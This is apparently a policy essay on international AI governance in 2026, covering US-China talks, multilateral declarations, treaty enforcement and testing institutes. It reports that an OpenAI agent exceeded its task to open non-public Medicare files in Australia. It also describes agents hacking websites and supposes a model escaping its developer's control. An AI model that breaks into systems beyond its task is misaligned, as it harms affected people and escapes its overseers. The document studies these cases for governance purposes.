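In November 2025 a UN General Assembly committee voted on two resolutions about military AI. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the broader one passed by 166 votes to 5, with five abstentions. It urged states to address the risks and arranged a three-day meeting in 2026 to discuss next steps. The United States had supported a similar resolution a year earlier but voted against this one, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The meeting itself would impose no controls, but the US delegation feared a path towards "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology".

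A year later, on 19 November 2026, President Trump addressed Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders in Shenzhen, China. He conceded that AI has "some bad elements" that need careful management. But he opposed "globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" it and added that "we won't allow that to happen", according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The last remark goes beyond a refusal to join, because a government that only wanted to protect its own freedom could let other countries make their own rules among themselves.

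Four days before the speech, the United States had signed a new multilateral text on AI, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The other nine signatories are Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. All ten take part in Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from raw materials and chips to data centres and the energy they use. According to VOA (2026), when the initiative began in December 2025, the State Department said that it wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use their position to pressure a country, and that it did not aim to isolate anyone.

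The full text, which appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), opens with the signatories' shared interest in "the sovereignty, security, and prosperity of our peoples". They declare a common understanding of two things that they need to protect. One is sensitive technology, which includes software and knowledge as well as goods, and whose theft or transfer could give a hostile actor a military or economic advantage. The other is critical infrastructure, such as ports, power supplies and communications networks. They also resolve to set up working groups. The five proposed groups would deal with:

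- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI in important industries
- cooperation along the supply chain
- safe harbours and hubs for supply chain security
- the security and resilience of AI

The signatories accept no limit on what models anyone may build, and they create no body that could impose one. They don't promise to test models or report accidents. They did not have to agree on a name for the technology either. According to a footnote, some of them take "super intelligence" to mean "artificial intelligence". Judged by obligation, precision and delegation, the text is soft, and states give up very little sovereignty by signing it.

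The San Francisco text is still a multilateral agreement, and the United States had also endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February, so it cannot be opposed to such agreements in general. The State Department even presented the San Francisco text with an argument that supporters of global rules also use. A News quotes it as saying, "No nation can secure the foundations of the SI era alone".

Perhaps, then, the Americans object to limits on development. This fits Trump's wording, Vance's speech and the absence of limits in the San Francisco Declaration. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* adds a motive: Trump has repeatedly warned that far-reaching international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China.

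But it doesn't explain the UN votes very well. The second resolution asked nuclear-armed states to keep humans in ultimate control of nuclear weapons, which would not slow down any AI company. It passed by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the United States again voted no. Yet in September 2026 Trump agreed with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, to set up a channel for urgent communication about AI incidents, according to Daily Sabah. The American government seems more willing to discuss the dangers of AI with one rival than with the whole UN.

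The United States has also been willing to impose limits on others. Its order of June 2026 cut foreign users off from Anthropic's newest models. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that, days before Trump's speech in Shenzhen, the United States moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips. In Krasner's terms, the second move may be a contract, if the countries agreed in return for something they wanted, or coercion, if they gave in to threats. Either way, Washington is asking other governments to accept less control over computers on their own territory.

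The United States seems to object to any process that might let other states limit American companies, which would explain most of this record. It will sign texts that serve its aims with partners it has chosen, and it will make deals directly with China. Two of its decisions fit this explanation less well. It endorsed the broad New Delhi declaration, and it stayed out of the Paris Call even though the Call gave no international body power over anyone. American officials may judge each text by what they expect it to lead to.

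This is a coherent position for the country with most of the leading developers. Any general limit on frontier models would fall mainly on American companies, and a body open to all states would give China a vote on such limits. Its weakness is that other countries must rely on American restraint. Krasner calls it "organized hypocrisy" when states profess a rule and act against it, and he considers this normal among states of every kind. A fair example is a government that invokes independence when it turns down global rules while telling other countries whom their data centres may serve.

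China criticised the San Francisco Declaration on similar grounds. VOA paraphrased Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, as opposing "closed, exclusive groupings". Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the signatories of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain". China has an obvious interest in making these criticisms because it is the main target of American chip controls.

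Other governments backed both approaches. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration less than two months after endorsing the Call for Control, which includes a request for mandatory testing. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, said that Germany and the Netherlands, which also endorsed the Call, were expected to join the Declaration the following week. These governments seem to regard secure supplies and limits on dangerous models as compatible.

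### The Medicare files

Australia had reason to want both a national safety institute and multilateral agreements. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an online portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until 10 September, at least ten weeks later. The portal was one of several websites that OpenAI's agents hacked into, and other labs soon reported similar incidents of their own, according to Daily Sabah.

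In Krasner's terms, Australia kept its authority, because OpenAI claimed no right to the files and no foreign government was involved. But it lost control, because something crossed the border that the government had not allowed and apparently had not noticed.

Australia had announced a national institute seven months before the break-in, but even at full strength the institute probably could not have prevented it. If OpenAI had let the institute test the model, the testers might have seen an agent go beyond its task, and they could then have warned government departments to check their websites. But OpenAI might not have agreed, since the arrangement was voluntary and companies kept new models even from the much larger British institute. Testers who examine a model for a few weeks also do not watch the thousands of agents that its developer runs.

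An institute would have been more useful afterwards. OpenAI would have had an obvious office to call, but the institute's staff would have had to wait for that call before they could explain to ministers what the agent could do with the files.

A duty to report across borders would have addressed the delay itself. Suppose Australia and the United States had both joined an agreement requiring each state to make its companies report any break-in by their agents to the affected government within three days. OpenAI would have had to inform Australia soon after discovering what its agent had done. Officials could have used the extra weeks to close the gap in the portal, look for other intrusions and decide whether to warn the public.

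The duty to report could have saved time only after OpenAI itself learned of the break-in. The agreement would need to define which incidents companies must report, or they would either send governments too many trivial reports or keep quiet about serious incidents. It would also need American legislation or regulation to support it, because a treaty binds states and this duty has to bind a company. The signatories of the Paris Call left all of these points open.

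The burdens and benefits of such a duty would be uneven. The United States would have to police its own developers to protect foreigners. Australia has no frontier company whose agents are likely to break into American systems, so it would give up very little. The Medicare case suggests that Australia would have more control over its own affairs with the agreement than without it.

### The view from states without leading developers

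Like Australia, most governments have no frontier developer to protect from foreign rules, and the companies that worry them answer to other governments. The United States is home to the five cloud companies that control about 70% of the world's computing power for AI, according to ARY News. The freedom that a state like Australia keeps by staying out of agreements may not be worth much, because it doesn't make the models it would be limiting and can barely inspect them.

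Stewart Patrick's *The Sovereignty Wars* (2017) opens with the 1919 quarrel over whether the United States should join the League of Nations. It distinguishes between authority (the right to make the final decision), autonomy (the freedom to act as one likes) and influence (the ability to shape what happens to one's country). An agreement can reduce a state's autonomy and increase its influence at the same time. A government that accepts a common rule on testing gives up the option of having no rule, but it may gain a say over what a company in San Francisco does before a release.

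The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, took this view at the Shenzhen summit, the day before Trump's speech. He called the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk" and said it was "past time" to develop international frameworks, Daily Sabah reports. Canada has its own institute, so he was proposing an agreement in addition to one. Britain has been more careful. In April Liz Kendall, then its technology secretary, announced closer work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. But she insisted this would not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States, on which its access to models depends.

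An agreement gives these states a say over American companies only if the American government joins or the companies submit to it voluntarily. The 20 countries behind the Call for Control could sign a binding treaty among themselves, but it would not bind the United States, where OpenAI is based. Poorer states might also find that a few powerful governments wrote the rules and expected everyone else to follow them. They would then have given up some sovereignty without gaining much influence.

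States can also gain some control over foreign companies by regulating what they sell, as the EU already does under its AI Act. Australia could require any company that offers AI services there to report a break-in by its agents, wherever the company runs them. Ordinary data-breach laws tend to make whoever holds the files responsible for reporting, which is of little use when the holder hasn't noticed the intruder. Australia could pass the reporting law without giving up any of its freedom or needing anyone else's consent.

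A state that regulates AI alone has less leverage if its market is small. OpenAI could hardly afford to leave the EU, but it might leave a smaller country rather than accept a rule it strongly disliked. Leaving would be harder if several countries adopted the same rule, but to keep the rule the same, each of them would have to give up the freedom to change it alone.

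## International coordination: which problems need promises between states

If several countries adopted the same rule on reporting AI security breaches, each would have good reason to keep to it, because companies could file the same report everywhere and a government that changed the rule alone would mostly make trouble for its own officials. A promise to delay a powerful model is harder to keep, because a government that quietly lets its companies carry on may gain a lead over countries that wait. States could agree on a reporting form at a meeting, but they might need inspectors and penalties to enforce the delay.

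### Common methods and mutual restraint

Suppose the British and Japanese institutes agree on a common method for reporting hacking tests, in which every report gives the number of attempts and the computing power the model could use. They can then compare results. They may argue at first over whose format to adopt, since one of them will have to change its habits. Once they have chosen, neither needs to police the other, because an institute that went back to its own format would lose the comparison and gain nothing.

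Under mutual restraint, each state gives up something it would like to do on condition that the others give it up too. They all prefer this to a race. But each would do better still if it broke the promise while the others kept it, and each knows that the others have the same incentive.

A single agreement can involve both problems. A government that has nothing to gain from using a different format may still gain from reporting dishonestly, for example by leaving out a result that embarrasses one of its companies.

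### A two-state example

In this example, states A and B each choose to restrain their developers or race for the most powerful model. Higher numbers are better, and A's result comes first in each cell. The numbers are invented and are not estimates of what AI is worth to any country.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If state B restrains, state A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. They both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had restrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A declaration in favour of restraint does not help by itself, because it does not change what either state gets by racing or restraining.

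Now suppose that the two countries' institutes test a new model, share the results and find that it often escapes its developer's control. Both governments conclude that racing while the other restrains is worth only 2, since the winner could be the first harmed by its own model. If B restrains, A now gets 3 by restraining and only 2 by racing. Mutual restraint has become stable, meaning that neither state can gain by changing its choice alone. But mutual racing is also stable, because a state that stops while the other continues gets 0 instead of 1.

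The outcome then depends on what each state expects the other to do. Let p be A's estimate of the chance that B will show restraint. A's expected payoff is 3p from restraint and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing. Restraint is the better choice if 3p > 1 + p, that is, if p is above one-half. Even an unenforceable promise can be useful here, because a believable statement from B may raise A's estimate above one-half.

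If the tests leave the value of racing alone at 4, the states have to make cheating less attractive in some other way. Suppose a state that breaks its promise has a chance d of being caught and, if caught, faces a penalty F. When B restrains, A can expect 4 − dF from cheating, which is less than the 3 it would get from restraint only if dF is greater than 1. With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty must exceed 10. At 25% it must exceed 4, the full value of racing alone, and at 50% it must exceed 2. States that cannot agree on harsh penalties can therefore partly compensate with better inspections.

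No court can easily fine a great power, so the penalty would probably have to come from the other state. B could, for example, respond to cheating by racing as well. Each round of mutual racing would lower A's payoff from 3 to 1. With a 25% chance of detection, A would expect to lose by cheating once if being caught led to more than two such rounds. The threat works only if later rounds matter, and a government that expects one breakthrough to settle the contest has little reason to fear retaliation.

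### When better knowledge is enough

The example suggests that national institutes can be enough when their findings change what governments want to do. If governments would still be tempted to cheat after seeing the findings, states need promises that others can verify and that have serious consequences if broken.

Knowledge gave governments much of their reason to protect the ozone layer. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting ozone-destroying chemicals would benefit the United States even if no other country joined in, so Washington had a reason to act that did not depend on other countries' promises. The Montreal Protocol still restricted trade with non-members so that factories could not simply move to countries outside it.

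Test results for AI can also encourage governments to race. A minister could read the tests of Mythos Preview as a warning to strengthen defences, but a military planner could read them as a reason to get such a model first. In the two-state example, the planner's reading would raise the value of racing alone above 4 and make restraint harder.

Governments also have to believe the tests. If American officials announced that racing was dangerous, Chinese officials would have some reason to doubt them, because the United States would benefit if only China slowed down. A shared test method would help if Chinese testers could use it to repeat the work on Chinese models. An agreement on methods is easy to keep, and by helping governments trust the results, it might also make some forms of restraint easier.

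### Detection and penalties in older treaties

Arms control agreements show that states may cheat when either detection or the penalty is weak. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections. Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union, a member, secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. The treaty itself offered so little chance of detection that even a severe penalty would have deterred very little.

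Detection is much better under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The organisation that implements it has 193 member states and can send inspectors to any of them, routinely or to investigate an accusation. Syria used chemical weapons anyway and failed to cooperate with inspectors. The other members suspended some of Syria's rights and privileges in the organisation, which probably mattered little to a government fighting for survival.

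Iran faced a heavier penalty when the UN Security Council imposed sanctions over its nuclear violations, and the negotiations that followed led to the 2015 agreement. But the United States later left the agreement and restored its own sanctions while Iran was still complying. Iran began to reduce its compliance as the sanctions tightened. A penalty is a poor deterrent if a state faces it even when it complies.

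The nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia had some of the most intrusive checks. Under START I, which preceded New START, inspectors could stay at certain sites around the clock and examine every vehicle large enough to carry a restricted item. New START relied more on periodic visits and data exchanges. When Russia suspended its participation in 2023, both governments said they would still respect the limits on warheads, but without inspections it was harder for each to confirm that the other was doing so. If they did stay within the limits, it was most likely because neither badly wanted to exceed them.

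AI developers would be harder to inspect than missile bases, since an outsider cannot easily tell a forbidden training run from other work in the same data centre. In the two-state example, the chance of detection, d, would be low, so the penalty, F, would have to be very large. Governments have not come close to agreeing on such penalties for AI.

### What one state can supply for everyone

Whether a problem needs promises between states depends on how many of them have to act, as well as on whether they want to cheat. In his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett distinguishes several kinds of global public good. A global public good is a benefit that one country can enjoy without leaving less for the others, and that is hard to deny to anyone. Some of these goods need only a single successful effort. If one country deflected an asteroid on course for Earth, every country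 would be safe, including those that had paid nothing.

Other goods fail if even one country fails to do its part. Barrett's classic example is smallpox eradication, in which health workers had to stop the disease everywhere because an outbreak in one country could spread to the rest. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, so for a time the whole campaign depended on one of the world's poorest countries.

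The science of evaluation is mostly a good that one capable state can supply. If the British institute invents a better way to test for loss of control and publishes it, Canada and Kenya can use it without depriving Britain of it. Britain also has a reason to fund the work alone, because it needs the test too. This is a strong argument for national institutes, and states don't need a treaty to get the benefit.

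The argument does not apply to secret test methods or unreleased models, which their owners can withhold. If one institute supplies nearly all the tests, a mistake by its staff may go unnoticed everywhere, so some duplication is worth the money.

Preventing dangerous releases is more like eradicating smallpox. If nine developers secure models that can design a biological weapon and a tenth publishes a similar one for anyone to download, the caution of the nine achieves little more than delay. Suppose, again for illustration, that 20 developers each have a 95% chance of avoiding a dangerous release in a given year, independently of one another. The chance that all 20 avoid one is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Making one developer perfectly safe raises this only to about 38%. If one instead becomes careless and its chance falls to 50%, the figure drops to about 19%.

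Only a few companies can build the most capable models for now, and most of them are American or Chinese, so an agreement to prevent the worst releases might need few members at first. More states would have to join over time, because open-weight models have been catching up with the best closed ones within months.

The comparison with smallpox is also flawed because nearly every government wanted to eradicate the disease, and those that failed usually lacked money or health workers, which richer countries could send. A weak participant in AI may likewise lack skilled testers, and a foreign institute could help it. But the problem may instead be a company that hopes to win customers by releasing its model freely. Unless the test results changed the government's mind, help with testing would do little about that, and other states would need a promise from that government and a way to check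 that it was kept.

### High compliance and shallow promises

Supporters of international agreements often point out that states keep most of their promises. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom caution that states may comply so well because they mainly promise what they already intended to do. They measure the depth of an agreement by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it, and by this measure most of the treaties they looked at were shallow.

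They also argue that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement, because states that give up more have more to gain by cheating. In the two-state example, if a stricter limit on AI raised the reward for racing alone from 4 to 6, and mutual restraint was still worth 3, dF would have to exceed 3. With a 25% chance of detection, the penalty would have to be above 12 instead of 4. Good behaviour under an easy agreement is therefore weak evidence of how the same states would behave under a demanding one.

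The 1996 article criticized a school of thought associated with the American legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes. Its members hold that states rarely break treaties on purpose. More often, they argue, the text is ambiguous, the government lacks the means to comply, or the change takes longer than expected. They therefore recommend clearer rules, openness and practical help, and see little need for punishment. Defenders of this view can reply that shallow agreements sometimes grow deeper as governments learn to trust one another and develop the staff and routines that compliance requires. The ozone agreements developed in this way, though they were also backed by trade restrictions.

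Scholars also disagree about whether legal promises change behaviour at all. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that governments that had accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments for ordinary foreign trade were less likely to impose such restrictions later. Jana von Stein objected in 2005 that governments already inclined to keep the rule were also more likely to accept it, and that the effect shrank greatly once she allowed for this. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared otherwise similar governments and still found an effect. Their exchange suggests that commitments can change behaviour somewhat, but that counting the states that comply exaggerates the effect.

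The New Delhi declaration is so vague that even perfect compliance would show almost nothing about its value. This objection is weaker for agreements on common methods. A promise to use the same test format is designed to require little of states, and it may be very useful because they do not want to break it.

### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

The talks between the United States and China in 2026 covered both common methods and restraint. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. On 20 September, just before the Washington summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Chip export controls were not part of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

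Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who already led the trade talks, also took charge of a new dialogue on AI. They held its first session that week, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The summit confirmed both the dialogue and the incident channel. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists them seventh. The White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes them in almost the same words, which suggests that officials had negotiated the wording.

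The United States and China both have good reason to use a hotline for AI incidents, because neither gains from a war that starts by mistake. Suppose an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, says it is unclear how Washington would assure Beijing that this was not a deliberate attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports his view that a hotline would be a step in the right direction.

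A phone call cannot prove that the caller is honest, though, because a government that had ordered an attack would also have reason to call it an accident. To be convincing, American officials would probably have to share evidence, such as records of the agents' actions and the instructions they had received. They might hesitate, since the same records could reveal how a company trains its models or what those models can do.

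Governments also need to hear about an incident before they can report it. OpenAI took at least ten weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare files. Chinese laboratories have a reason to stay silent because, says Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, they are afraid of damaging reputations they are already struggling to build abroad. In October, investigators reported that agents linked to Tencent, a Chinese technology company, were seeking information from a map app. Tencent's AI division said that the activity came from evaluations of other companies' models and that it had found no deliberate targeting, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). The channel would be much more useful if companies had to inform their own governments, and each country could require this without waiting for the other.

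By mid-November the emergency mechanism was still not operating, though eight weeks is not long for rival governments to set up a secure system. Officials relied largely on direct contact between senior people, according to Reuters sources cited by VOA. Observers did not know whether the two sides had defined an "incident" or decided who would staff each end of the line, both of which an official would want to know before deciding whether to call. In September the two militaries had agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", which could help if officials mistook an AI incident for a military attack.

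The dialogue may also produce common testing methods. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange would require capable testers on both sides, so the weakness of the American center and the uncertain authority of its Chinese counterpart could limit the two governments' cooperation.

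### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Restraint came up more directly before and during the Shenzhen summit. Earlier in November, Trump had told CBS News that he did not mind guardrails but did not want to put the United States in "a deep second position". He also claimed that China had no guardrails beyond Xi's word, but Khaleej Times notes that China has complex rules on AI use and that some Chinese companies deliberately limit their models' hacking abilities.

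Trump's remarks closely match the reasoning in the two-state example, since he feared that his country would restrain itself alone. If he really believes that China will not restrain itself, he would have reason to keep racing even if tests convinced him that winning alone was worth only 2. He also said in September that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Someone who thinks the race will have one final winner has little reason to worry about retaliation in later rounds. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI for competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

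Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the APEC summit, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. China's official account is Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent gave CNBC the fullest American account of what they agreed on AI, in a television interview that The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes at length. Trump also said that both leaders want regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

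| Matter | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue's name | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| The technology's name | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | The September list has no such agreement |
| Human control | Humans should take part in any military decision that AI makes, and AI should not take major military action on its own | AI should always remain under human control; the Shenzhen account does not mention military decisions |
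| Safety rules | Both leaders want regulations | The two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against risks |

The difference over human control is the most important. Bessent described an agreement between two presidents, while Xinhua attributed a general statement to Xi and did not present it as an agreement on military AI. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, and "human control" is broad enough to include it. But if a Chinese commander later let an AI system choose and strike targets alone, American diplomats could not point to a clear promise in China's account of the meeting.

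Bessent's version is also ambiguous. Keeping humans involved in "any military decisions" would cover a drone that picks its own target, but a rule for "major military actions" might not. He did not define "major", and a person could count as "involved" by planning an operation days earlier or by approving each strike. Fakti.bg's *Trump and Xi agree on human control over military AI* points out that his remarks left unclear whether the two sides had agreed on any written mechanism. By 28 November neither government had explained how the pledge would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Nor had they said what "minimum" guardrails for AI would include.

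Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would probably ask whether either country had planned to launch a major operation without a human decision. That seems unlikely, because generals and presidents rarely want to give up control of a war. If neither had, both countries can keep the promise while changing almost nothing they do, and their compliance will not show that they are ready for stricter limits. In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden had already agreed on a narrower version, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

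The promise could become much deeper without any change in its wording. If AI systems learn to detect and answer an attack in seconds, a military that waits for a human may lose to one that does not. Each side would then gain by cheating, and the other would struggle to notice, because a missile looks the same whether a person or a program launched it. It would be sensible to define the promise now, while neither side has much to lose. The reply to Downs and colleagues, that shallow agreements can deepen, depends on governments using the early years this way.

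There is little sign in the wider relationship between the United States and China that they will move quickly. China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, while Trump rejected global regulation on the day he met Xi, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Chan thinks that Trump's confidence in America's lead makes him more willing to talk, but that an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Talking is easier for a country that feels safely ahead than accepting a limit that would let its rival catch up.

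Washington is also trying to preserve that lead without China's consent. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the November US limits on remote access to advanced chips, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Access to chips is probably the strongest reward or penalty the United States could use to secure Chinese restraint. But China has no reason to hold back its models in exchange for chips if Washington intends to restrict chip access whatever China does.

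## Legitimacy: who has the right to set the rules

The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). If the two governments agreed on limits for frontier models, nearly every leading developer would have to obey them, but the other 191 UN members would have had no part in the decision. Many of those states might welcome the limits and still question what gave the United States and China the right to decide how much risk everyone else should live with.

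Legitimacy is the right to make rules or judgements that others have reason to respect. People also use the word for the belief that a body has this right. Pollsters can measure this belief, but it may be mistaken.

A legal rule can lack legitimacy. South Africa's parliament followed its own procedures when it passed the apartheid laws, but it had no right to impose them on a majority who could not vote. Legitimacy also differs from popularity. Judges can rule against the wishes of most voters and still have the right to decide the case. An AI company may have hundreds of millions of satisfied users who never agreed that it should set the limits on dangerous models.

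### Consent, procedure and results

Political scientists usually trace legitimacy to participation, results and procedure. Fritz Scharpf described the first two in his 1999 book *Governing in Europe*, and Vivien Schmidt added procedure in a 2013 article on the European Union.

- Consent and participation ("input"): the people who live under a decision had a say in it, directly or through representatives.
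- Fair and open procedure ("throughput"): officials decide competently and in the open, listen to those affected and answer for mistakes.
- Good results ("output"): the decisions solve the problems that people need solved.

Schmidt argued that good results can partly make up for weak participation, and vice versa. Good procedure cannot replace either, but secrecy or corruption can discredit a body that does well on both.

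In "The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions" (2006), Allen Buchanan, a philosopher, and Robert Keohane looked for a standard of legitimacy for international bodies, which have no world electorate to approve them. They thought state consent was too weak a test by itself, because many governments do not represent their people and poor countries often have no real choice about joining. They also thought demanding a global democracy was unrealistic.

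To be legitimate under Buchanan and Keohane's standard, an international institution must have the continuing consent of democratic states. It must not persist in serious injustices, such as violating basic human rights. It must provide benefits that no feasible alternative would, and its conduct must roughly match its stated rules and aims. Outsiders must also have enough reliable information to judge whether it meets these conditions, and the institution must be willing to change in response to what they find.

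Buchanan and Keohane were writing about bodies that make rules and penalize those who break them. A testing body that only publishes its findings claims much less authority, so it needs less justification. But if foreign governments have no other source of test results, its findings may in practice determine which models their citizens use.

### National institutes, at home and abroad

The British institute does fairly well on participation within Britain because it answers to ministers, who answer to an elected parliament. China's association does less well because Chinese citizens do not choose their government in competitive elections.

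Neither institution answers to people abroad. The British institute helped to test the safeguards of Fable 5, which Anthropic then sold around the world. If its testers had tried the safeguards only in English and missed a weakness in Swahili, Kenyans could have suffered without having a British member of parliament to complain to. A UN press release, quoted in IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*, warned that the impacts of AI could fall on people "without their having any say". The warning was about developers' decisions, but testers' decisions can affect foreigners too.

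Many countries also rely on American or European regulators to judge medicines, and few people find that outrageous. But a health ministry that doubts an American decision can usually read the trial data or ask for more, whereas hardly any government can repeat a test on an unreleased AI model.

The British institute has published its methods and admitted errors, such as the badly configured router in its Zero Energy test. The American center answers to an elected president but has published little since the summer, so foreigners have less reason to accept its judgements, and Americans cannot easily assess its work either.

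### The capture argument

Critics of national institutes also worry that they depend on the companies they test. Economists call a public agency "captured" when it comes to serve the industry it is supposed to watch, an idea that George Stigler made famous in an article of 1971. Applied to AI institutes, the argument has four premises:

1. An institute cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer supplies it.
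2. A developer can refuse to supply the next model if the results embarrass it.
3. An institute without new models has little to do, so its managers have a reason to keep developers content.
4. Managers act on this reason often enough to affect which tests they run or how they word the results.

If all four are true, other people have less reason to respect what the institute says, however skilled its staff are.

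The claim about access is true of nearly every national institute, but not of the EU's AI Office, which has legal powers to demand access. The Stack reports that a UN expert panel reached a similar view of the whole field in July 2026, writing that without rigorous independent assessment, "assurance of safety largely depends on developer goodwill". The panel also found that safety tools often rely on the limited test data that companies disclose, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*.

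The institutes are also tied to AI companies through their staff. Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung all worked at OpenAI before they joined the American or British institute. Former employees may go easy on old colleagues or hope to return to the industry. They may also know better than anyone where a company's tests are weak, so past employment alone proves very little.

There is less evidence that developers punish institutes for harsh results. Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from the British testers, but White House pressure is a more likely reason than revenge for an earlier test. In December 2025 the British institute reported that its testers had found ways past the safeguards of every system they had tried, and companies kept giving it models. The safeguard findings are better evidence of the institute's independence than its alarming findings about models' hacking abilities,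 because a company may be happy for the public to learn how powerful its model is but has no such reason to welcome news that its safeguards failed.

Companies also have something to lose from a captured institute, because Anthropic or OpenAI can cite a British test as reassurance only if customers and governments believe the testers would have reported a problem.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether managers soften their findings, because a softened report looks much like an honest report on a safer model. A second team could repeat a sample of the tests, or an auditor could compare drafts with the published versions. Tanner and colleagues report that researchers and officials who met in July to discuss the summer's summits generally agreed that the world needs independent evaluators besides the institutes.

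Capture by governments looks like a more immediate danger than capture by companies. The White House has drawn the American center closer while the center has largely stopped publishing, and the administration also wants American companies to win a race with China. A law that guaranteed an institute access to models and the right to publish would weaken the hold of both companies and ministers. The risk of capture is a good reason to check an institute's work, but it does not show that the British institute has been captured.

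### The UN's scientific panel

The UN has tried to give everyone a source of evidence that no single government controls. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and in February 2026 it appointed 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They review existing research and cannot make rules.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a much wider base than any national institute. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to its *FAQ*. The secretary-general chose 40 candidates, considering expertise, region and gender. The 19 women and 21 men come from all five UN regions, with no more than two members of any nationality.

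The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay and the United States against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. That leaves 72 of the 193 member states with no recorded position. The American delegate objected "with sovereignty in mind" and called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, although her government had let the founding resolution pass by consensus six months earlier. Ukraine's delegate feared a conflict of interest, saying that the expert nominated by Russia helped to manage a leading state-owned bank.

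By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, the lack of consent from a large democracy matters, though how much depends on what the Panel does. American consent matters little for forty scientists summarising published research, but it would matter more if a UN agency wanted to inspect American laboratories.

The governments that set up the Panel disagreed about whether to give more weight to government participation or to independent procedure. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted more say in nominating experts and a loose link through which governments could offer guidance, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had earlier proposed letting an advisory council review the experts'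 annual report, to balance independence with political legitimacy. The richer countries largely won, since the Panel's findings do not need UN approval.

The Panel's procedure is still open to criticism. Members must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, but after the vote in February, Britain's delegate also urged them to agree on how they would handle evidence and disagreements, and to publish the rules. In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued that the Panel's first report left it unclear how members understood, secured and demonstrated their independence.

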